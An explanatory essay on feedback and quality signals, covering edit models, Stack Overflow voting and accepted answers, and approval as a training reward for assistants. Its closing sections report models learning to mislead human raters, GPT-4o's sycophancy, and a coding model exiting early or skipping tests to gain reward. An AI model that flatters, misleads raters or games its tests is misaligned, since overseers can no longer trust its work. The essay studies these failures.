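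The researchers trained one model to write feedback and another to edit replies. At first, the edit model returned about 30 per cent of replies unchanged, even when the feedback clearly described a problem. Human editors keep most of the words in a reply, so a model that learns to imitate them word by word can do quite well by copying everything.

To stop the edit model from returning replies unchanged, the researchers built preference pairs that ranked a good edit above either an unchanged reply or an edit that ignored the feedback. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it for reinforcement learning, after which the edit model no longer returned unchanged replies.

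They tested the system on Arena Hard, a collection of difficult requests on which a language model judges the replies. The original replies came from a Llama model that Nvidia had trained further:

| Who gives feedback | Who edits | Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody (original reply) | 85.0 |
| The original model | The original model | 84.6 |
| Trained feedback model | The original model | 85.4 |
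| Nobody | Trained edit model, before reinforcement learning | 84.5 |
| Trained feedback model | Trained edit model, before reinforcement learning | 86.4 |
| Trained feedback model | Trained edit model, after reinforcement learning | 87.0 |

Asking the original model to criticise and revise its own work didn't help on these requests, although it made replies on another test about 60 per cent longer. Using both trained models gave the best result, but the differences are small given the margin of error of about 1.5 points on each score. The evidence is stronger for Llama 3.3, a weaker model, whose score rose from 62.4 to 74.8 with both trained models.

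On a test with easier requests, an edit model that received no feedback did better than one that received it. Specific criticism seems to matter most when a reply has faults that are hard to find.

The researchers then used the Nvidia model to write eight drafts per request, with 16 pieces of useful feedback on each, and had another model pick the best revision. This raised the score to 92.7 but required generating about 16 times as much text. In a small test, people rated the revised reply better than the original for 16 requests, worse for 7 and about the same for 21.

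### Training a model to correct itself

A single model could also learn to do both jobs, but the reward needs care. Suppose that a model attempts a problem twice and that a program can check each attempt. Each right answer is worth 1 and each wrong answer 0. The developer could score only the second attempt, score the improvement from the first to the second, or add both scores and count the second double:

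| First attempt | Second attempt | Second only | Improvement | Both, second counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If training rewards only the second attempt, the model can put all its effort into the first and copy it as the second, much as Nvidia's edit model did, so it gets little practice at finding mistakes. Rewarding only the improvement makes the best strategy to make a mistake on purpose and then fix it. The combined score is highest for a model that is right from the start, but it still rewards repairing a real mistake.

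Such training needs a reliable check, because a model that judges its own answers can miss its mistakes and may also make correct answers wrong. A critic can miss mistakes too.

### Revising a reply and correcting the model

Suppose an assistant recommends `compiler.parse`, and the user replies that it doesn't work in Python 3. The assistant then suggests `ast.parse`, which solves that user's problem. But the model hasn't changed, so it will probably give somebody else the same wrong answer. On Stack Overflow, the edit in September 2022 corrected the answer for everyone who opened the page afterwards. A shared store of corrected answers could do something similar for assistants, but without one, changing the model's answers takes further training.

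To train an assistant to give the repaired answer on its first attempt, the developer should pair the original question with that answer and leave out the wrong reply and the complaint. Wang and colleagues ran their feedback and edit system on about 22,000 prompts and trained models to produce the final replies directly. Llama 3.3's score on Arena Hard rose from 62.4 to 88.8, with no feedback or editing at the time of use. A much smaller Llama model went from 18.3 to 55.5. Training on revised replies can therefore improve a model's first attempts. But the replies also became much longer, and average scores can't show whether a particular mistake has gone.

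To check that, a developer would have to ask about Python code in several ways and see whether the model still recommends `compiler.parse`. The developer should also ask about Python 2, where the old command works, in case the model has learned to reject it everywhere.

A bad correction is also harder to undo in a model than on a forum. A forum author can restore one answer without affecting any other page. Further training adjusts numbers that the model uses for many subjects, so a developer usually can't remove one bad correction without affecting other answers. Returning to an earlier copy of the model would discard the good corrections made since. The developer therefore has more reason than a forum reviewer to test a repair before accepting it.

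## What votes measure

Voting on an answer takes one click and requires no comment, edit or explanation, so the score mixes very different judgements. Some voters have run the code, some recognise the method, and others have only glanced at the top answer and agreed with earlier voters. Stack Overflow sorts answers by score, so readers are likely to treat it as a guide to correctness.

### Votes for insecure code

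Security is hard for voters to judge because insecure code often runs well. A Java program may fail to connect to a server because it can't verify the server's certificate, the digital document that proves the server's identity. A programmer can remove the error by setting the program to accept every certificate. The program then connects, but an attacker can impersonate the server.

Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, compared the votes for secure and insecure Java answers. They found 25,855 pieces of code that seemed to use security libraries. Because that was too many to read, they kept only the 8,690 that had a near-copy elsewhere in the collection. They checked these by hand against a list of known faults, such as trusting every certificate or writing a secret key into the program. Almost two thirds of the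 pieces they checked had nothing to do with security. The rest came from 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

Insecure answers had a mean score of 14, compared with 5 for secure answers. Their pages also averaged 36,508 views (36,580 in the paper's table), compared with 18,713. More views bring more votes, but the popularity of the questions doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Dividing the mean score by the mean number of views gives about 0.38 points per thousand views for insecure answers and 0.27 for secure ones.

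That correction is rough, because the site counts views of the whole page, not of each answer. The same calculation also gives the opposite result in two of the five subjects that Chen and colleagues covered:

| Subject | Secure: mean score | Secure: points per 1,000 views | Insecure: mean score | Insecure: points per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure connections (SSL/TLS) | 7 | 0.33 | 18 | 0.48 |
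| Encryption with a shared key | 5 | 0.31 | 7 | 0.42 |
| Encryption with a public key | 5 | 0.42 | 8 | 0.84 |
| Hashes (short fingerprints of data) | 5 | 0.24 | 14 | 0.19 |
| Random numbers | 1 | 0.97 | 21 | 0.37 |
| All | 5 | 0.27 | 14 | 0.38 |

The means also misrepresent the typical answer. When Chen and colleagues compared the two groups by rank, which limits the influence of extreme scores, they found no difference (p = 0.97). A small number of insecure answers with very high scores must have raised the mean. In this study, the score was almost useless for telling secure and insecure answers apart, and some of the most popular answers were insecure. These results don't show that voters generally prefer insecure code.

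Reputation was a slightly better guide. Of 208 answers by "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 points, 71 (34 per cent) were insecure, though the paper's introduction gives 26 of 72 (36 per cent). If all 208 answers belong to the main sample, 47 per cent of the answers by other users were insecure.

Chen and colleagues suggest that trusted users may have earned their points in other subjects. One user with 27,700 points gave code to two askers who wanted different modes of encryption. The two programs differed mainly in a few letters, "ECB" in one and "CFB" in the other. ECB is insecure, but the user didn't mention this, and a voter without specialist knowledge had little chance of noticing the problem from such a small difference.

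The researchers think people voted for the code that trusts every certificate mainly because it was simple and stopped the error. If so, the votes accurately recorded what the voters had checked. Few of them would have seen a warning. The largest group of insecure near-copies contained 32 snippets of this kind. Only one answer warned against using the code in a finished product, six had a comment about the weakness, and the other 25 had no warning.

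Some voters couldn't have known that an answer was insecure. Four of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 used version 1.0 of TLS, a standard for secure connections, before its weaknesses became known. A vote from 2009 still counts towards the score years later, and an old answer has had more time to collect votes than a newer, secure one.

The sample is also limited to Java code that people had posted more than once. Such code gets more views than code posted only once. "Secure" means only that the code had none of the faults on the list. The results may therefore not hold for ordinary programming questions, where a wrong answer often fails as soon as somebody tries it.

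### Where votes do follow quality

Voters seem to do better when they can see the difference in quality. Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow*, cite earlier research in which the community preferred Python code that broke fewer rules of the language's style guide. *GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches* (2025), a study of code quality on Stack Overflow, also concludes that the community seems to pay more attention to higher-quality solutions. Neat code can still be wrong, so these results are only indirect evidence about correctness.

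Answers by experts also get more votes, but the effect is tiny. *Using digital traces to analyze software work* (2025) estimated users' expertise in 237 skills. A 10 per cent rise in the relevant skill was associated with 0.14 per cent more votes and a 0.1 percentage point higher chance of writing the top-voted answer. If this pattern holds for larger differences, someone with twice the expertise would get only about 1 per cent more votes.

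The clearest evidence in favour of voting comes from an experiment with questions that had known answers. In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) recruited about 1,800 people online and asked them, for example, how many dots a picture contained. A third of them wrote down a guess. The others chose the better of two answers, which the researchers had generated and ordered at random. Half of this second group saw the top answer falsely labelled as the most popular.

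People chose the top answer 52 per cent of the time without the label and 59 per cent with it. The researchers used these choices to build a model in which some people favour the top answer, some guess at random, and the rest choose whichever answer is closer to their own estimate. They then simulated a site that ranks answers by popularity. When one answer was much better than the other, it always reached the top eventually, but when the two were close in quality, the worse answer could take an early lead and keep it.

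A simplified version of the model shows why there is a threshold. Suppose 18 per cent of voters always choose the top answer and the other 82 per cent judge for themselves. If two answers are equally good, the top one gets 18 + 41 = 59 per cent of the votes, as in the experiment. Now suppose the second-placed answer is better. If 55 per cent of the independent voters prefer it, it gets 45 per cent of all votes (0.82 × 0.55) and stays second. If 70 per cent prefer it, it gets 57 per cent and rises to the top. It needs the support of about 61 per cent of independent voters to overtake the other answer.

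Burghardt and colleagues point to a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with music. When listeners saw songs ranked by popularity, the best songs tended to end up near the top and the worst near the bottom, but songs of middling quality could end up anywhere in between.

Voting should therefore be good at separating an answer that works from one that clearly doesn't, but much less reliable for choosing between two answers that both seem to work. Voters can judge only the differences they can see. The insecure Java code is an extreme case, because most voters probably saw no difference between the secure and insecure versions.

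### Position, length and earlier votes

Real voters also respond to how the page presents an answer. In *The myopia of crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2017) studied votes from 2009 to 2014 in 250 communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. They used a dozen features of each answer to predict which answer would get the next vote. Besides whether the asker had accepted the answer, the strongest predictors were its position on the page and its share of the words in all the answers to the question. The writer's reputation, the number of links and the readability of the text mattered much less.

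Position and share of words mattered more as the number of answers grew. With enough answers on the page, a formula that used only position predicted the next vote about as well as one that used every feature. The researchers suggest that people who see many answers stop comparing them carefully and choose one that is easy to notice.

Top answers may get more votes simply because they are better, and longer answers because they contain more useful information. Burghardt and colleagues reply that the effects of position and length grow with the number of answers, which neither explanation requires. They also found that an answer's word count had a slightly negative effect once they accounted for its share of the total words, which suggests that a long answer gains votes by taking up more of the page than the other answers. But they couldn't rule out that people who vote later, when there are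 more answers, take less care.

An experiment can settle part of this by randomizing the order of the answers. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, showed paid workers real questions from a site for English learners, with the answers in random order, and asked them to pick the most correct one. Some workers saw no scores, while others saw invented scores, with the highest always at the top.

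When workers saw eight answers with scores, 68 per cent of their choices were in the top half of the list, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When they saw two answers with scores, 58 per cent chose the top one. The order was random, so quality can't explain this. The size of the score made no significant difference once the researchers took position into account. Workers apparently took the presence of scores as a sign that the order meant something.

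When workers saw two answers without scores, they preferred the second one, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

### Separating the biases on the real site

Outside researchers usually can't rearrange answers on a live site. In the site's records, good answers tend to appear near the top, get many early votes and come from experienced writers, so researchers can't tell from a simple comparison which of these led to later votes.

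Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram tried to separate voter bias from answer quality in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019). Crowd Dynamics Lab's *Votes as Social Judgement*, a plain-language account of the work, explains that newer members of Stack Exchange sites contributed fewer answers than early members. The researchers wondered whether newcomers were giving up because voters were biased against them rather than because their answers were poor.

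They used a method from economics called instrumental variables. Here, it requires something that changes a person's reputation but has no other connection to the votes on that person's next answer. The researchers chose the popularity of the questions the person had answered before. Suppose Alice and Beth write equally good answers, but Alice happened to pick questions that more people read. She'll have collected more upvotes without being any better at answering. If her next answer also gets more votes than Beth's, her reputation is a likely cause.

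The calculation has two steps:

predicted reputation = a + b × popularity of earlier questions

votes on the new answer = c + d × predicted reputation

The first step keeps only the part of a person's reputation that comes from having answered popular questions. In the second step, *d* measures how much that part affects votes. The researchers also adjusted for the popularity of the new question.

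To estimate the effects of position and earlier votes, they used how soon an answer arrived and whether it was the first, second or third, since an early answer has more time to collect the first votes. They treated the first 5 to 30 per cent of the votes on a question's answers as the early votes, then estimated how those votes and the resulting position affected later votes. They also adjusted for reputation, because experts may answer sooner.

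They applied the method to the Stack Exchange sites about English, mathematics and general computer use, and left out Stack Overflow because it was much larger. *Modeling the Successes and Failures of Content-Based Platforms* (Dev, 2021) compares the results with those of ordinary regression, which measures only correlation. Ordinary regression overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and understated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9. Some of what looked like herding, the tendency to follow votes already visible, therefore came from something else. This fits the experiment with invented scores, where position also mattered more than the scores.

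Reputation points had only a small effect on an answer's score, but gold badges, which the sites award for rare achievements, had a larger one. On the English site, the estimates were 0.087 for reputation and 0.382 for gold badges, both on a logarithmic scale. For an answer that would otherwise score 9, doubling the writer's reputation would raise the expected score to about 9.6, and a first gold badge would raise it to about 12.

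The estimate for gold badges may be too high. The researchers calculated the effects of badges and points separately, but answering popular questions earns both, so some of the effect they attribute to gold badges could come from points or from other badges. The method also depends on assumptions that data can't confirm, including the assumption that the order in which answers arrive is unrelated to their quality. People who answer later may have learned from earlier answers or be filling a gap those answers left.

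Dev and colleagues propose hiding scores until a person has voted, or delaying the vote. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman also suggest hiding scores, as well as showing fewer answers, for instance by removing old, unpopular ones. Neither group tested its proposals on a live site. Removing unpopular answers risks removing a correct one that nobody has noticed.

### What readers go by

People who only read a page may respond to different things from those who vote. In *The impact of surface features on choice of (in)secure answers*, van der Linden, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 1,188 participants that varied the answers' amount of explanation, score, acceptance mark and code security. The amount of explanation affected which answers people chose, but the score and the acceptance mark had no significant effect.

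Participants' reasons suggest that an answer's appearance gave them false confidence in it, whether or not the code worked, was secure or had the community's support. A high score for a secure answer may therefore do little to keep readers from choosing an insecure one with a fuller explanation. In the ChatGPT study described earlier, thorough, readable answers similarly helped to hide errors.

Figl and colleagues had 91 people rate code in an imitation of Stack Overflow. Code with explanatory notes inside it was rated more helpful than the same kind of code without them, while score and position had no significant effect. The position result may still be consistent with the voting studies, because these participants were rating code, whereas voters often pick one answer from a list, and a study of 91 people could easily miss a preference as small as 52 to 48.

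Votes affect even readers who ignore the scores, because votes determine which answer appears first. Anyone who stops at the first answer that looks convincing is relying on earlier voters, perhaps without realising it.

### Adjusting the votes

*Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (Liu, Wang and Lee, 2025) presents a method meant to remove the estimated effects of position and earlier votes from answers' scores. The method estimates how people would have voted on an answer if it had appeared in a different position with different votes already on display.

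The method starts by reconstructing the history of each question. For every vote, Liu and colleagues work out which position the answer held at that moment and which votes it already had. They then assume that the chance of the next vote being an upvote is:

P(upvote) = sigmoid(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The letters mean:

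- *q*: the quality of the answer, which the method has to estimate
- *R*: the share of the answer's earlier votes that were upvotes
- *L*: the answer's length relative to the other answers
- *D*: its position on the page, where 1 is the top
- λ, ν and β: the strength of the effects of earlier votes, length and position

Take two answers of equal quality, with q = 0, and set λ = 1, β = 2 and ν = 0. One is at the top with 90 per cent upvotes, and the other is third with 50 per cent. The first has a total of 0.9 + 2/2 = 1.9, which gives a 0.87 chance that the next vote is an upvote. The second has a total of 0.5 + 2/4 = 1.0, which gives a chance of 0.73. Exchanging their upvote shares or positions shows how much each contributes:

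| Position | Share of earlier upvotes | Total inside the sigmoid | Chance of an upvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

In practice, the method estimates quality from votes by finding the values of *q*, λ, ν and β that make the recorded votes most probable, with a penalty on extreme values. Each answer has its own *q* and each question its own ν, while λ and β apply to the whole community.

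Suppose each of the two answers then received 80 per cent upvotes while its position and displayed share stayed the same. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a total of about 1.39. Position and earlier votes contribute 1.9 for the top answer, so its quality must be 1.39 − 1.9 = −0.51. They contribute only 1.0 for the third answer, so its quality must be 0.39. The third answer's quality is higher because it received the same percentage of upvotes with less help from position and earlier votes.

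Finally, the method predicts each answer's chance of an upvote across the range of positions and vote shares found in the community, and combines the predictions. If the two situations in the example were the only ones and equally common, the top answer would have an average upvote chance of 0.71 and the third answer 0.85, so the site would put the third answer first.

The method also accounts for the order in which votes arrive. In one invented case, an answer received three upvotes and then three downvotes, while another received them alternately. Both ended with a score of zero. The method rated the first answer lower (−0.146 versus −0.118) because its first downvote went against a unanimous majority and so counted more.

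### How well the adjustment works

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on artificial votes, for which they knew the true quality of each answer. In all eight communities they reported in detail, the adjusted ranking was closer to the true ranking than the ordinary ranking by votes was. But they generated the artificial votes with their own formula, so the test mainly shows that the method works if its assumptions are correct.

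The study then used real votes from the 120 largest communities on Stack Exchange, including some within Stack Overflow. Nobody knew the true quality of these answers, so GPT-4o rated how helpful each one was. The study measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For comparison, it included a 2016 method that corrects for herding but can't correct for position at the same time.

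| Community | Ordinary votes | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| React, a programming tool (on Stack Overflow) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Ask Ubuntu | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| MathOverflow | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Politics | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Philosophy | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Code Golf Meta (discussion of a site for programming puzzles) | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

By this measure, the new method agreed with GPT-4o more closely than either alternative did in 75 per cent of the 120 communities. The improvement is fairly consistent, but agreement remains low. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.18 means the two rankings put 59 per cent of answer pairs in the same order. For React, the figure for ordinary votes was 54 per cent, and chance would give 50.

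These low figures are hard to interpret because either the votes or GPT-4o could be a poor guide to quality. GPT-4o saw the question, the answer and several comments, but it didn't run any code. The researchers justified using it partly by noting that GPT-4, an earlier model, did well on a test of general question answering. That is weak support for using GPT-4o to judge programming answers, and the researchers want to bring its ratings closer to human ones.

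They also compared the rankings with the tone of the comments under each answer, and the new method did best in 74 per cent of communities. This check isn't independent, because GPT-4o rated the tone of the comments and the helpfulness of the answer in the same request, with instructions to consider the comments when judging helpfulness. A polite comment can also point out a serious error, as the one about `overflow:hidden` did.

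The method also assumes that length is the only visible feature of an answer that can affect both its earlier votes and the next one. A well-known author, a clear layout or working code could do the same, and the method may count their effects as quality. It has no record of people who read an answer without voting, so it treats an answer upvoted by ten of a thousand readers the same as one upvoted by ten of twenty, if the answers' positions and voting histories match.

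Liu and colleagues used only questions with at least five answers besides the accepted one, which excludes most questions on the network. In Burghardt and colleagues' data from 250 communities, questions had fewer than two answers on average, and a question with only one answer has nothing to re-rank.

A better test would use answers whose correctness is already known, such as the 1,429 that Chen and colleagues checked for security. The adjustment might lower some old, insecure answers that kept their rank because of an early lead in votes. But it can't correct a mistake that most voters share. If people upvote code that accepts every certificate because it stops the error, they'll probably do so wherever it appears on the page, and the method will estimate a high *q* for it. For such cases, Chen and colleagues recommend that the site run automatic security checks on new and old answers and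 put a warning on any that fail.

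## The accepted answer and the single user's verdict

Only the asker can mark an answer as accepted. The mark is one person's report, usually made soon after the answer appears, that the answer worked for them. Unlike the asker, many of the people who vote on an answer never had the problem it is meant to solve.

### What acceptance records

According to Meta Stack Exchange's guide to accepting answers, askers can accept one answer, starting 15 minutes after posting the question, and get 2 points if somebody else wrote it. Votes become fixed after a grace period, but askers can move or withdraw their acceptance at any time. The guide recommends waiting 24 to 48 hours if no answer is fully satisfying, because a question with an accepted answer tends to get less attention. It advises askers to choose the answer that helped them personally the most. Microsoft's *Accept answer*, a help page for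 its question-and-answer site, warns that an accepted answer isn't always the best or final one.

The guide advises askers to consider accepting the best answer even if none is suitable, so readers can't tell from the mark whether an accepted answer fixed the problem. On some sites, such as Worldbuilding, which is about invented worlds, askers can't test the answers. One user there admitted accepting a few answers just for the attempt to help.

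Programmers can usually test an answer. The asker has the failing program, the data and the right version of the software. In a Meta Stack Exchange discussion, one user argued that askers have a reason to try a solution, while people without the problem often upvote whatever looks convincing. The asker may be the best judge of whether an answer stops their error.

The asker's verdict covers only what they have had time to see. In Burghardt and colleagues' data from 250 communities, half of the answers that askers eventually accepted appeared within 4.47 hours of the question. Many faults take longer to show. A program may work on the asker's small file and run out of memory on a large one a month later.

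### How well the mark tracks quality

Askers are poorly placed to judge security, because they can see that a program connects but not that an attacker could connect too. Of the 1,429 Java answers that Chen and colleagues checked for security, askers had accepted 536, and 239 of these (45 per cent) were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. The accepted mark therefore gave readers practically no information about security.

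Acceptance may have given some information about whether the code ran. Of the 32 near-copies of the code that trusts every certificate, askers had accepted 13 (41 per cent). The largest group of secure near-copies contained 65 snippets posted in reply to questions about logging in to Facebook. Most didn't solve the asker's problem, and askers had accepted only 18 (28 per cent). Two groups are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference is what one would expect if askers accept code that stops the error. The 45 per cent figure isn't an error rate for accepted answers in general, since most faults are easier for an asker to notice than insecure code.

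Askers don't always compare the answers carefully either. Burghardt and colleagues found that askers relied even more than voters on an answer's position and the space it took up. Perhaps some of them read down the page and stop at the first answer that works. In that case, the mark isn't evidence about the answers below it, which the asker may never have tried. Because votes determine the order, the asker's choice also depends partly on earlier voters.

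Acceptance also influences votes. Voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before. The researchers take this as a sign that voters trust the acceptance mark. But in the years they studied, acceptance also moved an answer to the top of the page, which alone could have won it votes. For this reason, Burghardt and colleagues excluded questions with an accepted answer when they compared the results of their later experiment on position with real votes. Whether trust or position explains the effect, a high score on an accepted answer is weaker confirmation than it looks, because some of the votes resulted from the acceptance. These problems also affect the many studies that use acceptance as their measure of a good answer.

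Accepted answers also go out of date. Of the obsolete answers that Zhang and colleagues identified from comments, 44.1 per cent were accepted. In a third of the cases, somebody added a new answer after the comment, though not always to replace the old one. The researchers found no askers who had then moved the mark to another answer. This is surprising among 52,177 threads, and it may partly reflect how the public records store a changed acceptance. But askers have little reason to return once their own program works.

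After a commenter called an answer obsolete, users did edit accepted answers more often than others (30.7 per cent compared with 24.8 per cent), though not every edit corrected the answer.

### Stack Overflow stops pinning accepted answers

For 13 years, Stack Overflow placed the accepted answer above all the others, whatever its score. One person's early verdict therefore decided what every later visitor read first. Users had asked the company to change this almost every year since 2013.

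As an April Fools' joke in 2021, the company built a system that reacted whenever someone copied text from the site and recorded the copying. Stack Overflow (2021) counted 40.6 million copies in two weeks. Of the copies from answers, 52.4 per cent came from answers that nobody had accepted. Among answers copied at least once, accepted ones averaged 6.5 copies and the rest 4.8, a modest lead even with the advantage of first place. Some questions had no accepted answer at all. Readers copied one answer with almost 5,000 upvotes 7,943 times, but the asker hadn't visited the site since 2010 and had never accepted anything.

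Stack Overflow's *The Loop* (2021) set out the company's plan for the next quarter, which included testing sorting by score against pinning the accepted answer, as part of a project on outdated answers. In September 2021, the company announced that Stack Overflow would now sort answers by score alone. It said the research supported the change but gave no figures. The accepted answer keeps its green mark, but its position now depends on its score.

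One user who disagreed imagined a 50-vote answer placed above a 30-vote answer that the asker had found most helpful, and asked whether the site no longer cared about the asker. Another replied that the asker's problem was already solved, so the order should serve new visitors. Several people wanted acceptance to break ties, which would make it worth half a vote in sorting. This is a sensible compromise for the many questions whose answers have a score of 0 or 1, where the asker's report that an answer worked may be the best evidence available.

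The company let its other sites decide for themselves. An early list had 28 sites in favour of removing the pin, including Mathematics and Physics, and 10 in favour of keeping it, including Code Review and Super User. One participant complained that perhaps 30 people were voting on behalf of sites with tens of thousands of users. In that discussion, the answer listing the sites' decisions was still pinned, and a user pointed out how useful that was. The person who had asked the question also needed to act on the answers. Codidact, a rival platform, planned to go further by letting askers say "this worked for me" without affecting an answer's score or position.

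Sorting by score gives old votes as much weight as new ones, so the company also developed a "Trending" sort that gives recent votes more weight. Suppose that each vote lost half its weight every year. An answer with 200 votes from five years ago would count for 6.25, and a new answer with 10 votes from this month would rank above it. But readers have to choose this order. In *Revisiting changes to answer sorting menu*, Stack Exchange kept the highest score as the default and reported that only about 0.25 per cent of visitors clicked the sorting buttons.

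### Approval as a training reward

When a user gives an assistant's reply a thumbs-up, or a paid rater approves it, one person has again judged an answer early. But training then adjusts the model to get more approval, so if some wrong answers please people as much as right ones do, the model can learn to produce them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to spot a model's wrong answers. The tasks were questions about long passages and programming problems, all with known correct results. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was right, both for answers the models gave before training and for those they gave after it. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people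 judged correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on the passages and 18.3 points on the programs.

A developer who tracked only approval could mistake this for progress. Suppose half of a model's answers about the passages are wrong both before and after training. If the share of wrong answers that people accept rises by 24.1 percentage points, they approve about 12 more answers in every 100, all of them wrong.

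Nobody had told the models to mislead. On the passages, they learned to support wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. On the programming problems, they wrote less readable code that passed the tests people tried but failed on other inputs. Wen and colleagues also tried a method that reads a model's internal activity and can detect models deliberately trained to deceive, but it didn't work on these models.

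Wen and colleagues used small models and judges who were short of time, so the figures won't carry over directly to current assistants. Someone who asks a forum about a broken program can spend all afternoon checking an answer, but many assistant users are closer to those judges because they rate a reply as soon as they have read it.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT partly because of this kind of feedback. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, on 25 April and began rolling it back three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

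According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered these ratings generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users can favour agreeable replies, and the company believed that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

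This is OpenAI's interpretation, and the company didn't publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The evidence supports the view that the ratings contributed but doesn't establish how much.

The checks before release had a similar weakness because they, like the training, relied on users' immediate approval. Automatic evaluations and a trial with a small group of users gave good results. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' reactions. In its first statement, the company acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

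On a public Q&A site, another reader might comment that an answer is bad even if the asker liked it. ChatGPT replies are private, so a user who likes a bad reply is usually the only person who judges it.

### Tests as the judge

Developers can avoid rewarding flattery by running the assistant's code and rewarding it for passing tests, whether or not anyone likes it. Like an asker's "it worked for me", a passed test shows only that the code did what was checked. Code that trusts every certificate would pass a test that only checks whether the program connects.

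In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) looked for such gaps in SWE-bench, the collection of real software bugs, by examining repairs from three AI systems that had passed its tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original human repair changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8 per cent of the AI repairs failed. They also generated new tests to compare the AI repairs with the human ones, and 29.6 per cent behaved differently. A bug can have several valid fixes, but manual inspection showed that more than a quarter of the differing repairs were definitely wrong. The gaps had inflated the systems' success rates by about six percentage points.

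Maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, expect more from a repair than passing tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had some maintainers review AI repairs. They would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Their objections included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program. The agents couldn't revise and resubmit their code after review, as a human contributor normally would, so the result doesn't show that the agents were unable to produce acceptable repairs.

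These repairs passed because the tests were incomplete. A model in training can also learn to bypass the tests. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI coding model that found two ways to do this. One made the program exit before all the tests had run, which the system recorded as a success. The other raised an error that caused the system to skip the tests. Both tricks earned the full reward, so training made them common until the researchers noticed and fixed the flaws.

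A forum asker can be wrong about an answer, but the answerer can't change the result on the asker's computer. An agent, however, often works on the same machine as its tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models exploit this. It alters tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by disregarding the instructions or tampering with the tests. On one version based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. Hiding the tests from the models reduced cheating to almost nothing, but also removed information useful for honest work.

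Tests have one clear advantage over an asker's verdict because a developer can rerun them on every new version and add more whenever users report failures, while an asker rarely retries an answer. The quality of the reward then depends on whether those reports reach the people who write the tests.

### Ratings after the consequences

Another remedy is to keep the human judge but ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose this in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). They argue that a person who rates a reply immediately is rating a prediction of how things will turn out, and that the reply can distort that prediction.

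In an invented example, a shopper asks whether an adapter fits her laptop. The answer isn't in the shop's listing, and the true chance of a fit is 30 per cent. An adapter that fits is worth 1 to her, one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0.

| Assistant's reply | What the shopper does | Rating straight away | Average rating after the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it fits" | Buys it | 1 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 |
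| "The listing doesn't say" | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on immediate ratings favours the false assurance, while training on later ratings favours the honest reply.

Waiting for real outcomes would slow training down, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. The assistant first talks with a user, who makes a decision. A language model then generates what happens next, such as the user discovering that a product lacks a feature. The user rates the conversation only after seeing this outcome, and the ratings are used to train the assistant by the usual methods. Language models also simulate the users during training.

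The researchers tried the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In the simulated shop, training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied at the time, but their purchases served them worse. Training on hindsight ratings improved both their satisfaction and how well their purchases served them. When people then used the assistants, the assistants trained on hindsight ratings helped them reach their goals more often and received higher ratings.

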